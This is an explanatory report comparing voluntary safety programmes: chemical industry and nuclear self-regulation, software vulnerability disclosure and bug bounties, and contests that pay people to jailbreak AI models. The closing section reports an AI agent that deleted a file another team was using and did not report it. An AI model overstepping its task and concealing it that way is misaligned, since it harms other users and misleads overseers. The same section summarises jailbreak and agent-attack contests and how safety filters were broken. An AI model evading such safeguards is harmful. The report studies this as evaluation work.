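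These estimates can't all be right, because every accident in the second row is also in the first, yet the second row's figure (6.70) is higher than the first's (4.31). Both reductions are significant only at the 10% level, which is weaker than the usual 5%. The data contain only 304 serious accidents, few for such an elaborate model.

As a check, the economists matched each member's plant with similar plants outside the programme. This method adjusts only for recorded differences, but it is less sensitive to the choice of instrument. The estimated reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 29% of the rate members would otherwise have had. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents in its first decade, but the evidence does not establish a reduction close to 69%.

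The benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. They suggest that either only the early joiners benefited or the rest of the industry had caught up.

### Compulsory certification after 2005

Critics had long blamed the programme's weak results on the lack of outside checks. From 2005 the association required every member to hire an independent auditor and complete a first round of audits by the end of 2007. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 plants owned by members and non-members before and after the change. They found that the audit requirement had no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

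Serious accidents are so rare that this study could easily have missed a real improvement. Members' plants had about 55 serious accidents in sixteen years, or three or four a year, in the larger sample that Li and colleagues used for their 2014 version. Two of those years had none, and one of them, 2004, came before certification began.

Pollution is a better test, since plants report it every year. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) covered 821 plants and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions on average. One likely reason is that the auditors certified management practices, so a company could pass without polluting any less. Li and colleagues, however, had cited an early draft of the study as evidence that members cut their emissions more after certification.

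### Why safety improved more than pollution

An explosion damages the company's own plant, injures its workers and raises its insurance costs, but most of the harm from toxic emissions falls on other people. The law also did not restrict several of the chemicals in the pollution data. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran add that safety can improve when senior managers pay more attention to it, because workers have good reason to cooperate, whereas cutting pollution often means buying new equipment. In their view, Responsible Care worked where it drew companies' attention to something already in their interest.

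State enforcement has also had modest measured effects. *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance* (1989) studied 6,842 American manufacturing plants and predicted that 10% more inspections with penalties would reduce accidents by 2%. Inspections, like membership of a voluntary scheme, aren't random, because inspectors often visit a plant after an accident. These results don't show whether inspectors or Responsible Care prevented more accidents. Members' plants were subject to the same inspections as other plants, so studies of the programme measure what it added to regulation and can't show how well it would have worked as a replacement.

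### A better reputation

Responsible Care was more successful at protecting the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King examined share prices after 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, the share prices of other companies in the same branch fell by an average of about 0.3% within five days of an accident. The average fall was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible after the scheme began.

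The damage to other companies shrank mainly for accidents at members' plants. Members were no better protected than non-members when another company had an accident. Barnett and King think communication explains this pattern, since members had opened their plants to visitors, advertised heavily and helped one another respond to emergencies. Investors may also have believed, perhaps rightly, that members' plants had become safer. The programme's effect is hard to separate from that of other changes after 1989, although Barnett and King found no sign that memories of Bhopal had faded.

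This success may have weakened the programme. Companies created it because each suffered from the others' accidents. Once investors stopped punishing the whole industry, members had less reason to pressure careless companies.

The American Chemistry Council reports that its members' employee safety record in 2024 was almost three times better than that of the chemical industry as a whole, and that their most serious process safety events had fallen by 22% since 2017. Neither figure is adjusted for the kinds of company that join, and the second includes no comparison with non-members. The council says it does not independently verify the data. The employee safety figure does not necessarily contradict the higher accident rate at members' plants in the 1990s, because a large plant can have more accidents than a small one but fewer per worker.

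### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They feared that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. INPO's founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted in Barnett and King).

INPO has about 300 staff and another 60 on loan from the industry. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) describes how it works. Stations send it performance data, and its teams visit to examine how they operate. If a team finds a serious shortcoming, it records the problem and its causes, and INPO works with the station to correct it. INPO also runs the accreditation of training programmes, with yearly oversight from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal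 agency that licenses reactors.

The main pressure comes from other utilities. Chief executives hear the results of reviews in person, and a plant's rating affects what it pays the industry's collective insurer, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. In its first fifteen years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular problems. INPO can also take its complaints to a company's board, which can lead to a change of leadership, according to a presentation published by CSIS, an American think tank. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, but a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

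INPO's board consists entirely of utility executives. The NRC describes this as an unusual step, in which the industry oversees INPO but also gives it the authority to press individual members for change. The arrangement can work despite the apparent risk of leniency because each executive has a strong interest in INPO being strict with the other utilities.

If persuasion fails, INPO can go to the regulator, the NRC. By 2000 it had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and the NRC carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox consider this the crucial difference from Responsible Care. They draw on Joseph Rees, who studied both programmes and called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Rees also noted that INPO had fewer members and that regulated utilities competed less. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission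 considered a similar body for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman said the body would have to be an addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

### How good is the evidence for INPO?

Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so there are no non-members to compare. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this as a general reason why the effects of such programmes are hard to identify in concentrated industries. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute other improvements to INPO, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained decades of experience.

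The United States has had no reactor accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979. By the rule of three, 47 years without one are still compatible with a risk of up to about 6% a year. Smaller events are more informative because they happen often enough to count. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled the effects of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. These results are encouraging, but reliability is only a partial guide to the risk of a meltdown, and any model of INPO's effects depends on an assumption about what utilities would have done without it.

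Other evidence comes from people who have seen INPO at work. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". A regulator's testimony is valuable, but Nieh has also cited the industry's safety culture to justify plans for fewer federal inspections. Outsiders can't check for themselves because INPO keeps its plant reports confidential. Even the official account comes partly from the industry, since INPO wrote a section of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026 for an international review of nuclear safety.

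The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably makes nuclear plants safer, because its inspectors have deep technical knowledge, its members can't easily ignore it, and it can call on a regulator. But this conclusion is based mostly on how INPO works and on expert opinion, without the thousands of measurements that support the case against Responsible Care's pollution code.

### New reactor companies stay outside

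INPO's nearly complete coverage may not last. In April 2026 Camacho reported that Natura Resources was the only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors that belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join, perhaps within the year. Three others said they might take part, and the remaining four either did not reply or did not say.

Some of their reasons make sense. INPO developed its methods for large conventional reactors, and many of the newcomers plan small ones with different cooling systems. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not yet explained how it would oversee such reactors. Companies also want to protect their designs from competitors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said that new businesses question any expense that does not directly help them make money.

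INPO had more success outside the pilot programme. It already had eleven reactor vendors in its supplier programme, had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and was talking to another five. Many newcomers were still years from producing electricity, and insurers may eventually push them to cooperate. But an accident at a newcomer would hurt the established utilities whether or not the newcomer had joined, so newcomers can free ride on a reputation that others built.

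The NRC, which serves as the backstop to INPO, was also cutting back its oversight at the White House's direction while putting more effort into licensing. The Department of Energy, rather than the NRC, authorises reactors in the pilot programme, and INPO had not decided what role to play there. It makes little sense to use INPO's oversight to justify fewer inspections of companies that INPO does not inspect.

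### From accidents to deliberate misuse

These results apply most directly to accidental dangers, such as a laboratory leak. A company has its own reasons to prevent an accident on its premises, and a good programme can strengthen them. Deliberate misuse is more like pollution, because the harm falls mainly on outsiders. The disappointing results on pollution are therefore a better guide than the encouraging results on accidents to how an unsupervised screening code would perform.

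If a third of chemical plants join a programme and halve their accidents, the industry's total falls by about a sixth, assuming all plants started with the same risk. Partial coverage does not reduce deliberate misuse proportionally when buyers can choose their supplier, because a buyer who intends harm can go to one outside the scheme.

INPO's methods would also be difficult to copy. An insurer can charge the operator of a badly run reactor more because the insurer would have to pay for any damage, but it has little reason to charge more to a DNA supplier whose products are hard to trace.

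Researchers could not easily repeat the Responsible Care studies for dual-use technology. King and Lenox could check the chemical industry's claims because federal law made plants publish their emissions, and they warned that doing the same would be almost impossible in many other industries. DNA suppliers have no similar duty to publish how many suspicious orders they receive, refuse or fill. A law requiring them to publish those numbers, even without setting a screening standard, would let outsiders check whether a voluntary code was working.

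## Records of software vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties

Unlike DNA suppliers, people who find software flaws usually date their reports and later publish them, so anyone can work out how long a company took to fix the flaw.

### One secret with two uses

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an outsider manipulate the computer running the software. The maker needs to know about the flaw to fix it, but an intruder can use the same knowledge to break in. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) compares a vulnerability to a secret that any number of people can hold at once. Someone who finds a flaw can't be sure that nobody else knows about it.

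A zero-day is a flaw for which the software's maker has not yet released a fix. The Stuxnet worm relied on four zero-days in Microsoft's software, according to *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In the private collection of exploits, or working attacks, that Ablon and Bogart examined, developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into an exploit.

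### The path of a report

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in products from Google and others, follows a typical version of this process.

1. **Discovery.** A researcher finds a flaw and gathers evidence that it is real.
2. **Private notice.** The researcher reports it to the maker, which starts a 90-day clock.
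3. **Fix.** The maker's programmers reproduce the problem, write a repair, test it and release it.
4. **Publication.** Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix, or when the deadline expires if there is none.
5. **Installation.** Users install the new version. Only then are they safe.

Attackers can sometimes learn of a flaw before users can get the fix, because open-source projects often put a repair in their public code before they release it to users. Schoen (2022) found that the developers of WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, took an average of 12 days to write a public repair and another 61 to ship it. During those 61 days, an attacker could read the repair and work out which flaw it fixed.

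Another delay occurs when a company uses another's code in its product and is slow to pass on fixes to that code. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero names the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without technical details. *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025) expresses mixed feelings about even this limited disclosure. Early notice lets other companies prepare for the fix, but attackers also learn where to look.

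### How the deadline became a penalty

In the 1990s, researchers who reported flaws privately could wait indefinitely for a fix. Some turned to full disclosure, publishing all the details at once on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. They argued that users had a right to protect themselves and that only embarrassment made companies act. Their critics replied that publication gave attackers instructions while users had no fix to install.

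A disclosure deadline is a compromise between publishing a flaw immediately and keeping it secret indefinitely. The maker gets the first chance to act but can't delay forever, and no regulator has to enforce the rule because the researcher can simply publish. Google published flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed in time. After the resulting controversy, it added a 14-day grace period, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported. Google Project Zero (2019) describes one maker whose monthly update was due two days after the deadline.

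Software makers usually meet the 90-day deadline for fixing reported flaws. Google (2015) reported that makers had fixed 85% of an early group of 154 flaws within that time. Schoen's figures for 2019 to 2021 were almost the same. Of 346 fixed flaws, 84% were fixed within 90 days, 10% in the grace period and 5% later. The average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021. These percentages leave out unfixed flaws. Including the 14 that makers declined to fix and the eight that were overdue lowers Schoen's 84% to about 80%.

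Schoen warns that vendors may handle Project Zero's reports faster than others because they trust the team and know it will publish. Chrome's developers took an average of 30 days to release fixes for flaws Project Zero reported. A broader study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, found an average of 81 days for flaws in the versions that ordinary people use. The two figures cover different years and different kinds of flaw, so the threat of publication may explain only part of the gap.

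The latest record is good, and the main exception is Google's own products. By 3 November 2026, makers had closed 57 of the reports listed for the year in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, 54 of them within 90 days. Six more were overdue and still open. Five of those concerned Google's Android software or Pixel phones, and three had been open since March. The team deserves credit for publishing its own employer's failures, but publicity evidently doesn't always get flaws fixed on time. For 46 of the 57 closed reports, the list also gives no date on which a fix first reached a user's device.

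### What bounties buy

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws. Netscape, an early browser company, started one in 1995, and most large technology firms now have them. In 2013 the computer scientists Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner found that the Chrome and Firefox bounties each cost about as much as one more security engineer. Outsiders found roughly a quarter of the flaws that the two browsers' developers fixed. The bounties were good value for the companies, partly because they did not have to pay people who searched and found nothing.

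In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 31,000 reports about Chromium and Firefox. Outsiders made 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones, and they found significantly different types of flaw from the companies' staff. This supports the argument for recruiting people with different training, since bounties would add little if outsiders found only what staff would have found anyway. The flaws that attackers had used differed from those that either group found, so a bounty can pay for fixing many flaws that no attacker would have used.

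Higher rewards seem to attract better reports. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, studied what happened after Google raised its top rewards by up to 200% in July 2024. The number of flaws reported to Google rose by about 13 a month, or 37%, though the study could not establish that the rewards caused the overall increase. The clearest growth was in reports of the most valuable flaws, which came from experienced participants and a few very productive newcomers. Some of those newcomers may have stopped searching other companies' products, so part of Google's gain may have been offset by fewer reports to those companies.

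### How often two people find the same flaw

If a researcher or a spy agency finds a flaw and tells nobody, users are safe from other attackers only until another attacker finds it too. Three studies have tried to measure how often such rediscovery happens.

| Study | What counted as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Others found and disclosed a flaw from one private collection of zero-days | 0.9% in 90 days, 5.8% in a year, 40% over 14 years |
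| Herr and colleagues | Two parties reported the same serious flaw in Chrome, Firefox, Android or OpenSSL | 12.7% overall, from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android |
| Atefi and colleagues | Two people reported the same flaw in a version in general use | 8.6% for Chromium, 9.3% for Firefox |

The RAND figure is low partly because the flaws RAND studied came from specialists who probably look in places that ordinary bug hunters don't. The Harvard team led by Herr counted reports on popular programs that many people test. The first version of its paper put the rediscovery rate at 15–20% a year, Naked Security reported. The team lowered its estimates after discovering that Google's testing software had generated some of the Chrome duplicates. It also dropped a claim that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.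 The revised rate could still be too low, because criminals who rediscover a flaw don't report it.

Disclosure can put users at risk, because a published fix shows attackers what was wrong and they can then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. In 2005 Eric Rescorla asked in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* whether searching for flaws was worthwhile, and doubted that it did much good in the long run.

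Assume that an attacker who knows of a software flaw will use it against everyone still exposed. If the finder stays silent, the expected share of users harmed equals the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw. If the finder discloses it, the expected share equals the share of users who don't install the fix. Disclosure is therefore better when the chance of rediscovery is larger than the share of users who don't install the fix.

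At RAND's rate of 5.8% a year, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within five years is about 26%. At the Harvard rate, treated as yearly, it is about 49%. If 20% of users never install the fix, keeping the flaw secret looks better over one year at either rate, and disclosing it looks better over five. If 30% never install it, secrecy looks better over five years at RAND's rate, but disclosure looks better at the Harvard rate. The flaws in RAND's collection lasted an average of 6.9 years, which favours using the five-year comparison.

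The comparison leaves out several factors. Many rediscoverers are honest, which weakens the case for disclosure, but a finder who keeps the flaw secret may use it or lose control of it. Ablon and Bogart add that fixing one flaw protects users only modestly if the program contains many similar ones.

Both sides of the debate over the American government's internal process for deciding which flaws to reveal have cited rediscovery rates. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observes that if rediscovery is rare enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to reveal flaws held by the National Security Agency. Herr told CyberScoop that the Harvard team's higher rate meant agencies should keep fewer flaws secret or apply stricter review to the ones they keep.

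### Heartbleed, XZ and the many-eyes theory

Heartbleed is the standard counterexample to the claim, often made by supporters of open-source software, that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." This flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts connections for much of the web, let strangers read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords and secret keys. It was in public code for more than two years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it independently within days of each other in 2014.

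Millions of people depended on OpenSSL, but the project had only one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Five reviewers will probably catch what one misses, but only if all five look, and companies that used the library for free could reasonably assume that someone else was checking it. Several of them sensibly responded to this free riding by paying into a common fund for such projects, but only after the Heartbleed disaster.

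The XZ case of 2024 was a deliberate attack. XZ Utils is a compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system, and one tired volunteer maintained it. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the volunteer to hand over more control. Jia Tan then released versions with a backdoor that could have given its creator access to a vast number of servers. Part of the malicious code was disguised as test data, and another part appeared only in the packaged release, so people reading the public code would not have seen all of it.

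Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second too long. He investigated and exposed the XZ Utils backdoor before it reached most ordinary Linux systems. Access to the source code helped him trace the cause, which he could hardly have done with closed-source software. But no review procedure caught the attack, and it would be rash to rely on another engineer investigating such a small delay.

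### Where disclosure breaks down

Many open-source projects still lack reliable funding for maintenance, according to *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). A 90-day disclosure deadline puts pressure on a company with a security department, but much less on a volunteer who has another job, no staff to assign and no sales to lose.

Even a prompt fix protects only the computers on which it is installed. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years without telling the company. Unknown hackers obtained the agency's exploit, EternalBlue, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. The hackers published the exploit in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to lock more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. Rediscovery rates don't measure this risk, because the attackers didn't need to find the flaw themselves.

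People who find vulnerabilities can also sell them. According to Herr and colleagues, criminals and other malicious buyers will almost always pay more than the software's maker. Brokers such as Zerodium have advertised payments of a million dollars or more for ways to break into iPhones. Coordinated disclosure therefore depends on finders turning down the highest offer out of conscience, concern for their reputation or fear of the law.

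Since September 2021, China has required makers to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours. The rules also restrict publication and forbid people to share undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the maker. Later that year an engineer at Alibaba privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, to the foundation behind it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because the company had not promptly told the ministry too. In 2023 researchers writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the ministry shares such reports with bodies connected to China's intelligence service. This central regulation has excellent coverage, but it may pass flaws to the kind of attackers that disclosure is meant to forestall.

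### What the state provides

Voluntary disclosure relies on public support. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each known flaw a number, so that a researcher, a software maker and a hospital's technicians can tell they are discussing the same one. Hundreds of organisations around the world assign the numbers, but MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the catalogue on a US government contract. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its funding would run out the next day. One agency had let the contract run down, and the system nearly lost its common index before the government extended the contract at the last moment, for eleven months.

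Testers also need protection from prosecution, because breaking into a computer is usually a crime whatever the motive. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy is weaker than a law because a later administration can withdraw it, and it does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. Belgium went further in 2023 by creating a legal safe harbour for testers who meet certain conditions, including prompt reporting.

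Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. While the law was in draft, security experts objected that a government store of unfixed flaws would tempt spies and thieves. The objection is fair, but the European duty is much narrower than the Chinese one because it covers only flaws that attackers are already using.

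### Too many reports

For thirty years this system was based on the assumption that finding flaws was slow, skilled work. AI first undermined that assumption by making worthless reports easy to write. The volunteers behind curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, received reports that confidently described functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, tried a form that asked people to declare their use of AI. According to LWN, it worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used AI. Banned users opened new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. The project ended its bug bounty in January 2026.

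Google, which has far more money, had the same problem. From 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its bounty for open-source software, blaming automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Markovic (2026), *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). People can send false reports with almost no effort, but reviewers must spend time checking each one, so a reward for the rare good report encourages people to send hundreds.

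By then, however, curl's problem had changed. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides of an October talk, describes reports that are mostly well made but very numerous. Each takes hours or days to assess, and the good ones take longer. Many describe ordinary bugs with no effect on security, and few include a fix. Stenberg also sees many duplicates, because several people run the same tools on the same code. If attackers run those tools too, the rediscovery rates measured before 2023 are now far too low, and keeping a flaw secret protects users for much less time.

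The strongest AI models find real software flaws in large numbers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before similar models became common. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from six outside firms, checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated serious and confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% were serious.

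Results vary from project to project. The curl team reviewed five flaws reported by a scan with the model and found one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. Five findings are too few to contradict the larger sample, and curl's developers had already checked their code unusually thoroughly.

Repairs have not kept up with reported flaws. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Most of the reports were still within the 90-day disclosure period, so the share will have risen since, but some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Within days, failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration suggested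 that hurried repairs were breaking systems. However, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs in November that the surge in patches had peaked.

AI also shortens the time for which secrecy can protect users. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn small public clues, such as a half-explained code change, into working attacks. Researchers can use the same ability to search for fixes that developers made in a project's main code but never added to released versions, as Roi Nisimi told Bressers in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (2026). A fixed 90-day wait makes less sense if an attacker needs only a day or two to work out the flaw, but a shorter deadline would be hardest on volunteers, who are already behind.

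Companies have proposed different ways to adapt. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-stage plan, which lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Writing for Red Hat, a Linux company, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI can't replace a process based on people and trust. Both approaches keep disclosure voluntary and don't increase the number of maintainers.

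Limiting early access to chosen defenders is easy to defend as an emergency measure because it gives them a head start, and Anthropic said in May that no company had safeguards strong enough for a general release. But a private company decided who was important enough to include. Anthropic offered open-source projects access through the Linux Foundation, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, but access helps only those with time to use it. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos found, which no volunteer project could do. Anthropic has since said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

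## Results of public contests and bounties that test AI models

Some AI developers now pay outsiders to find flaws in their models. These flaws are harder to repair than ordinary software bugs because nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards.

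### How a contest works

The organisers first decide what the model must not do, such as answer a set question about chemical weapons or show one patient's medical records to another patient. Some contests are open to anyone, while others accept only vetted applicants, usually because winning would mean obtaining dangerous biological information. Participants try to make the model break the rule, and a grader, often another AI model, decides whether they succeeded. Top prizes have ranged from a graphics card to $50,000. The organisers sometimes publish the conversations afterwards and sometimes publish nothing.

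Most biology and chemistry bounties pay the full reward only for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on all the questions. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) defend this rule in *Constitutional Classifiers*, arguing that people without training would need reliable, detailed answers about nearly every step of making a weapon. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed by the rule because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. This objection is strongest for attackers with scientific training, who may need only one missing answer.

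### DEF CON, 2023

The first big public event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised it. Mislove (2023) described it in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, written for the White House science office, which supported the event. Eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, supplied models (Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*). Each participant had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks (*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*).

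OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the organisers' summary of the contest, in which 2,244 people produced more than 17,000 conversations in two and a half days. The most successful attempts to make the models fail looked much like ordinary use, so a user could get a false or biased answer by accident. A filter that looks for suspicious wording would miss such cases.

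The event was much less useful for holding companies to account. The published data did not identify which company's model had produced which answer. Some companies had entered research models with little safety training, while others entered finished products with extra filters. Outsiders therefore can't use the data to check whether a particular company fixed its model's failures or improved its next model. In its follow-up contest, AI Village asked for major flaws in a language model instead of one-off jailbreaks, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*. A developer can do more with a report of a general flaw than with a single bad answer.

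### 1.8 million attempts on 22 models

Gray Swan, a security start-up, ran a much larger contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Its sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Participants attacked agents, which are AI models that can use tools such as email or a database to carry out a task. The contest used 22 models and 44 simulated workplaces, and the organisers hid the models' names. AISI and its American counterpart coordinated the judging, and prizes totalled $171,800.

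*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break AI models, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Participants repeatedly broke every model. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the organisers' main measure was the success rate per session, which averaged 12.7%. The two rates differ because a session can contain many attempts, so comparisons between contests depend on which rate the organisers used.

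Gray Swan then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. Two of these models had not been in the contest and were released at about the same time, so their developers had little chance to learn from it. Most agents broke the rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries. More capable models were not consistently safer, which is a reason to doubt that these weaknesses will disappear as models improve. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same company shared many weaknesses.

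### Anthropic's filters before and after repair

Anthropic has published the clearest record of a repair. It invited 405 people to attack a prototype set of filters around one of its Claude models, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. According to the company's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. In the paper of the same title, Sharma and colleagues found that no one got answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. Participants did extract some harmful information, and they exposed a programming error that let the model continue briefly after a filter had flagged its answer.

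In a one-week public test of Anthropic's filters in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get an AI model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The filters held for five days, but over the last two days four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

The second result is unsurprising given the first. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak among 183 participants is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.6% per participant. At that rate, 339 similar people would produce five or six universal jailbreaks, and the 339 participants in the second test produced one. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different questions and probably different versions of the filters, but the first result clearly did not show that a universal jailbreak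 was impossible.

According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's older system checked the user's request and the model's answer separately, and some attacks exploited that separation. The newer filters read the answer together with the request. The table counts serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got harmful answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

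| Version of the filters | Queries by testers | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| A cheaper version in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The rate fell by about half, but the counts are small. If the second version had been no better than the first, it would still have had two or fewer of their 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. Anthropic then built a final version, which survived more than 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, whereas the 2025 filters had refused 0.38%. These results are reasonable evidence that the bounties led to better filters.

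Results also depend on the testers' skill. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that made the two-stage version answer every question in full detail. But expert testers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A determined state or criminal group would resemble those experts more than the average bounty participant.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

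OpenAI has run a series of similar bounties for biology, but has published much less about what they found. The first, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), opened in July 2025 with a ten-question challenge for an agent version of ChatGPT. The next, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several different prompts. In April 2026, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the challenge to five questions and covered the model only in a desktop coding tool.

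In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme and raised the top reward to $50,000. Applicants state their affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI did not mention in the announcement whether anyone had won an earlier round or what it had fixed as a result. The higher reward could mean that earlier rounds had attracted too few good testers or that the company thought a jailbreak had become more dangerous, but outsiders can't tell which.

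Independent tests by the non-profit FAR.AI offer some indirect evidence. In July 2026 it estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 resisted jailbreaking, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300.

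OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that concern weapons, but a company that pays people to attack its filters probably also spends more on building them. Four models are far too few to separate the effect of the bounties from that of the extra spending. The studies of Responsible Care had the same problem of self-selection.

### Giving every model the same test

Contests are a poor way to track progress because their targets, prizes and participants change each time, whereas a fixed test gives each new model the same tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, publishes results from 17 fixed tests. One measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks when nobody is attacking them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file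 that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

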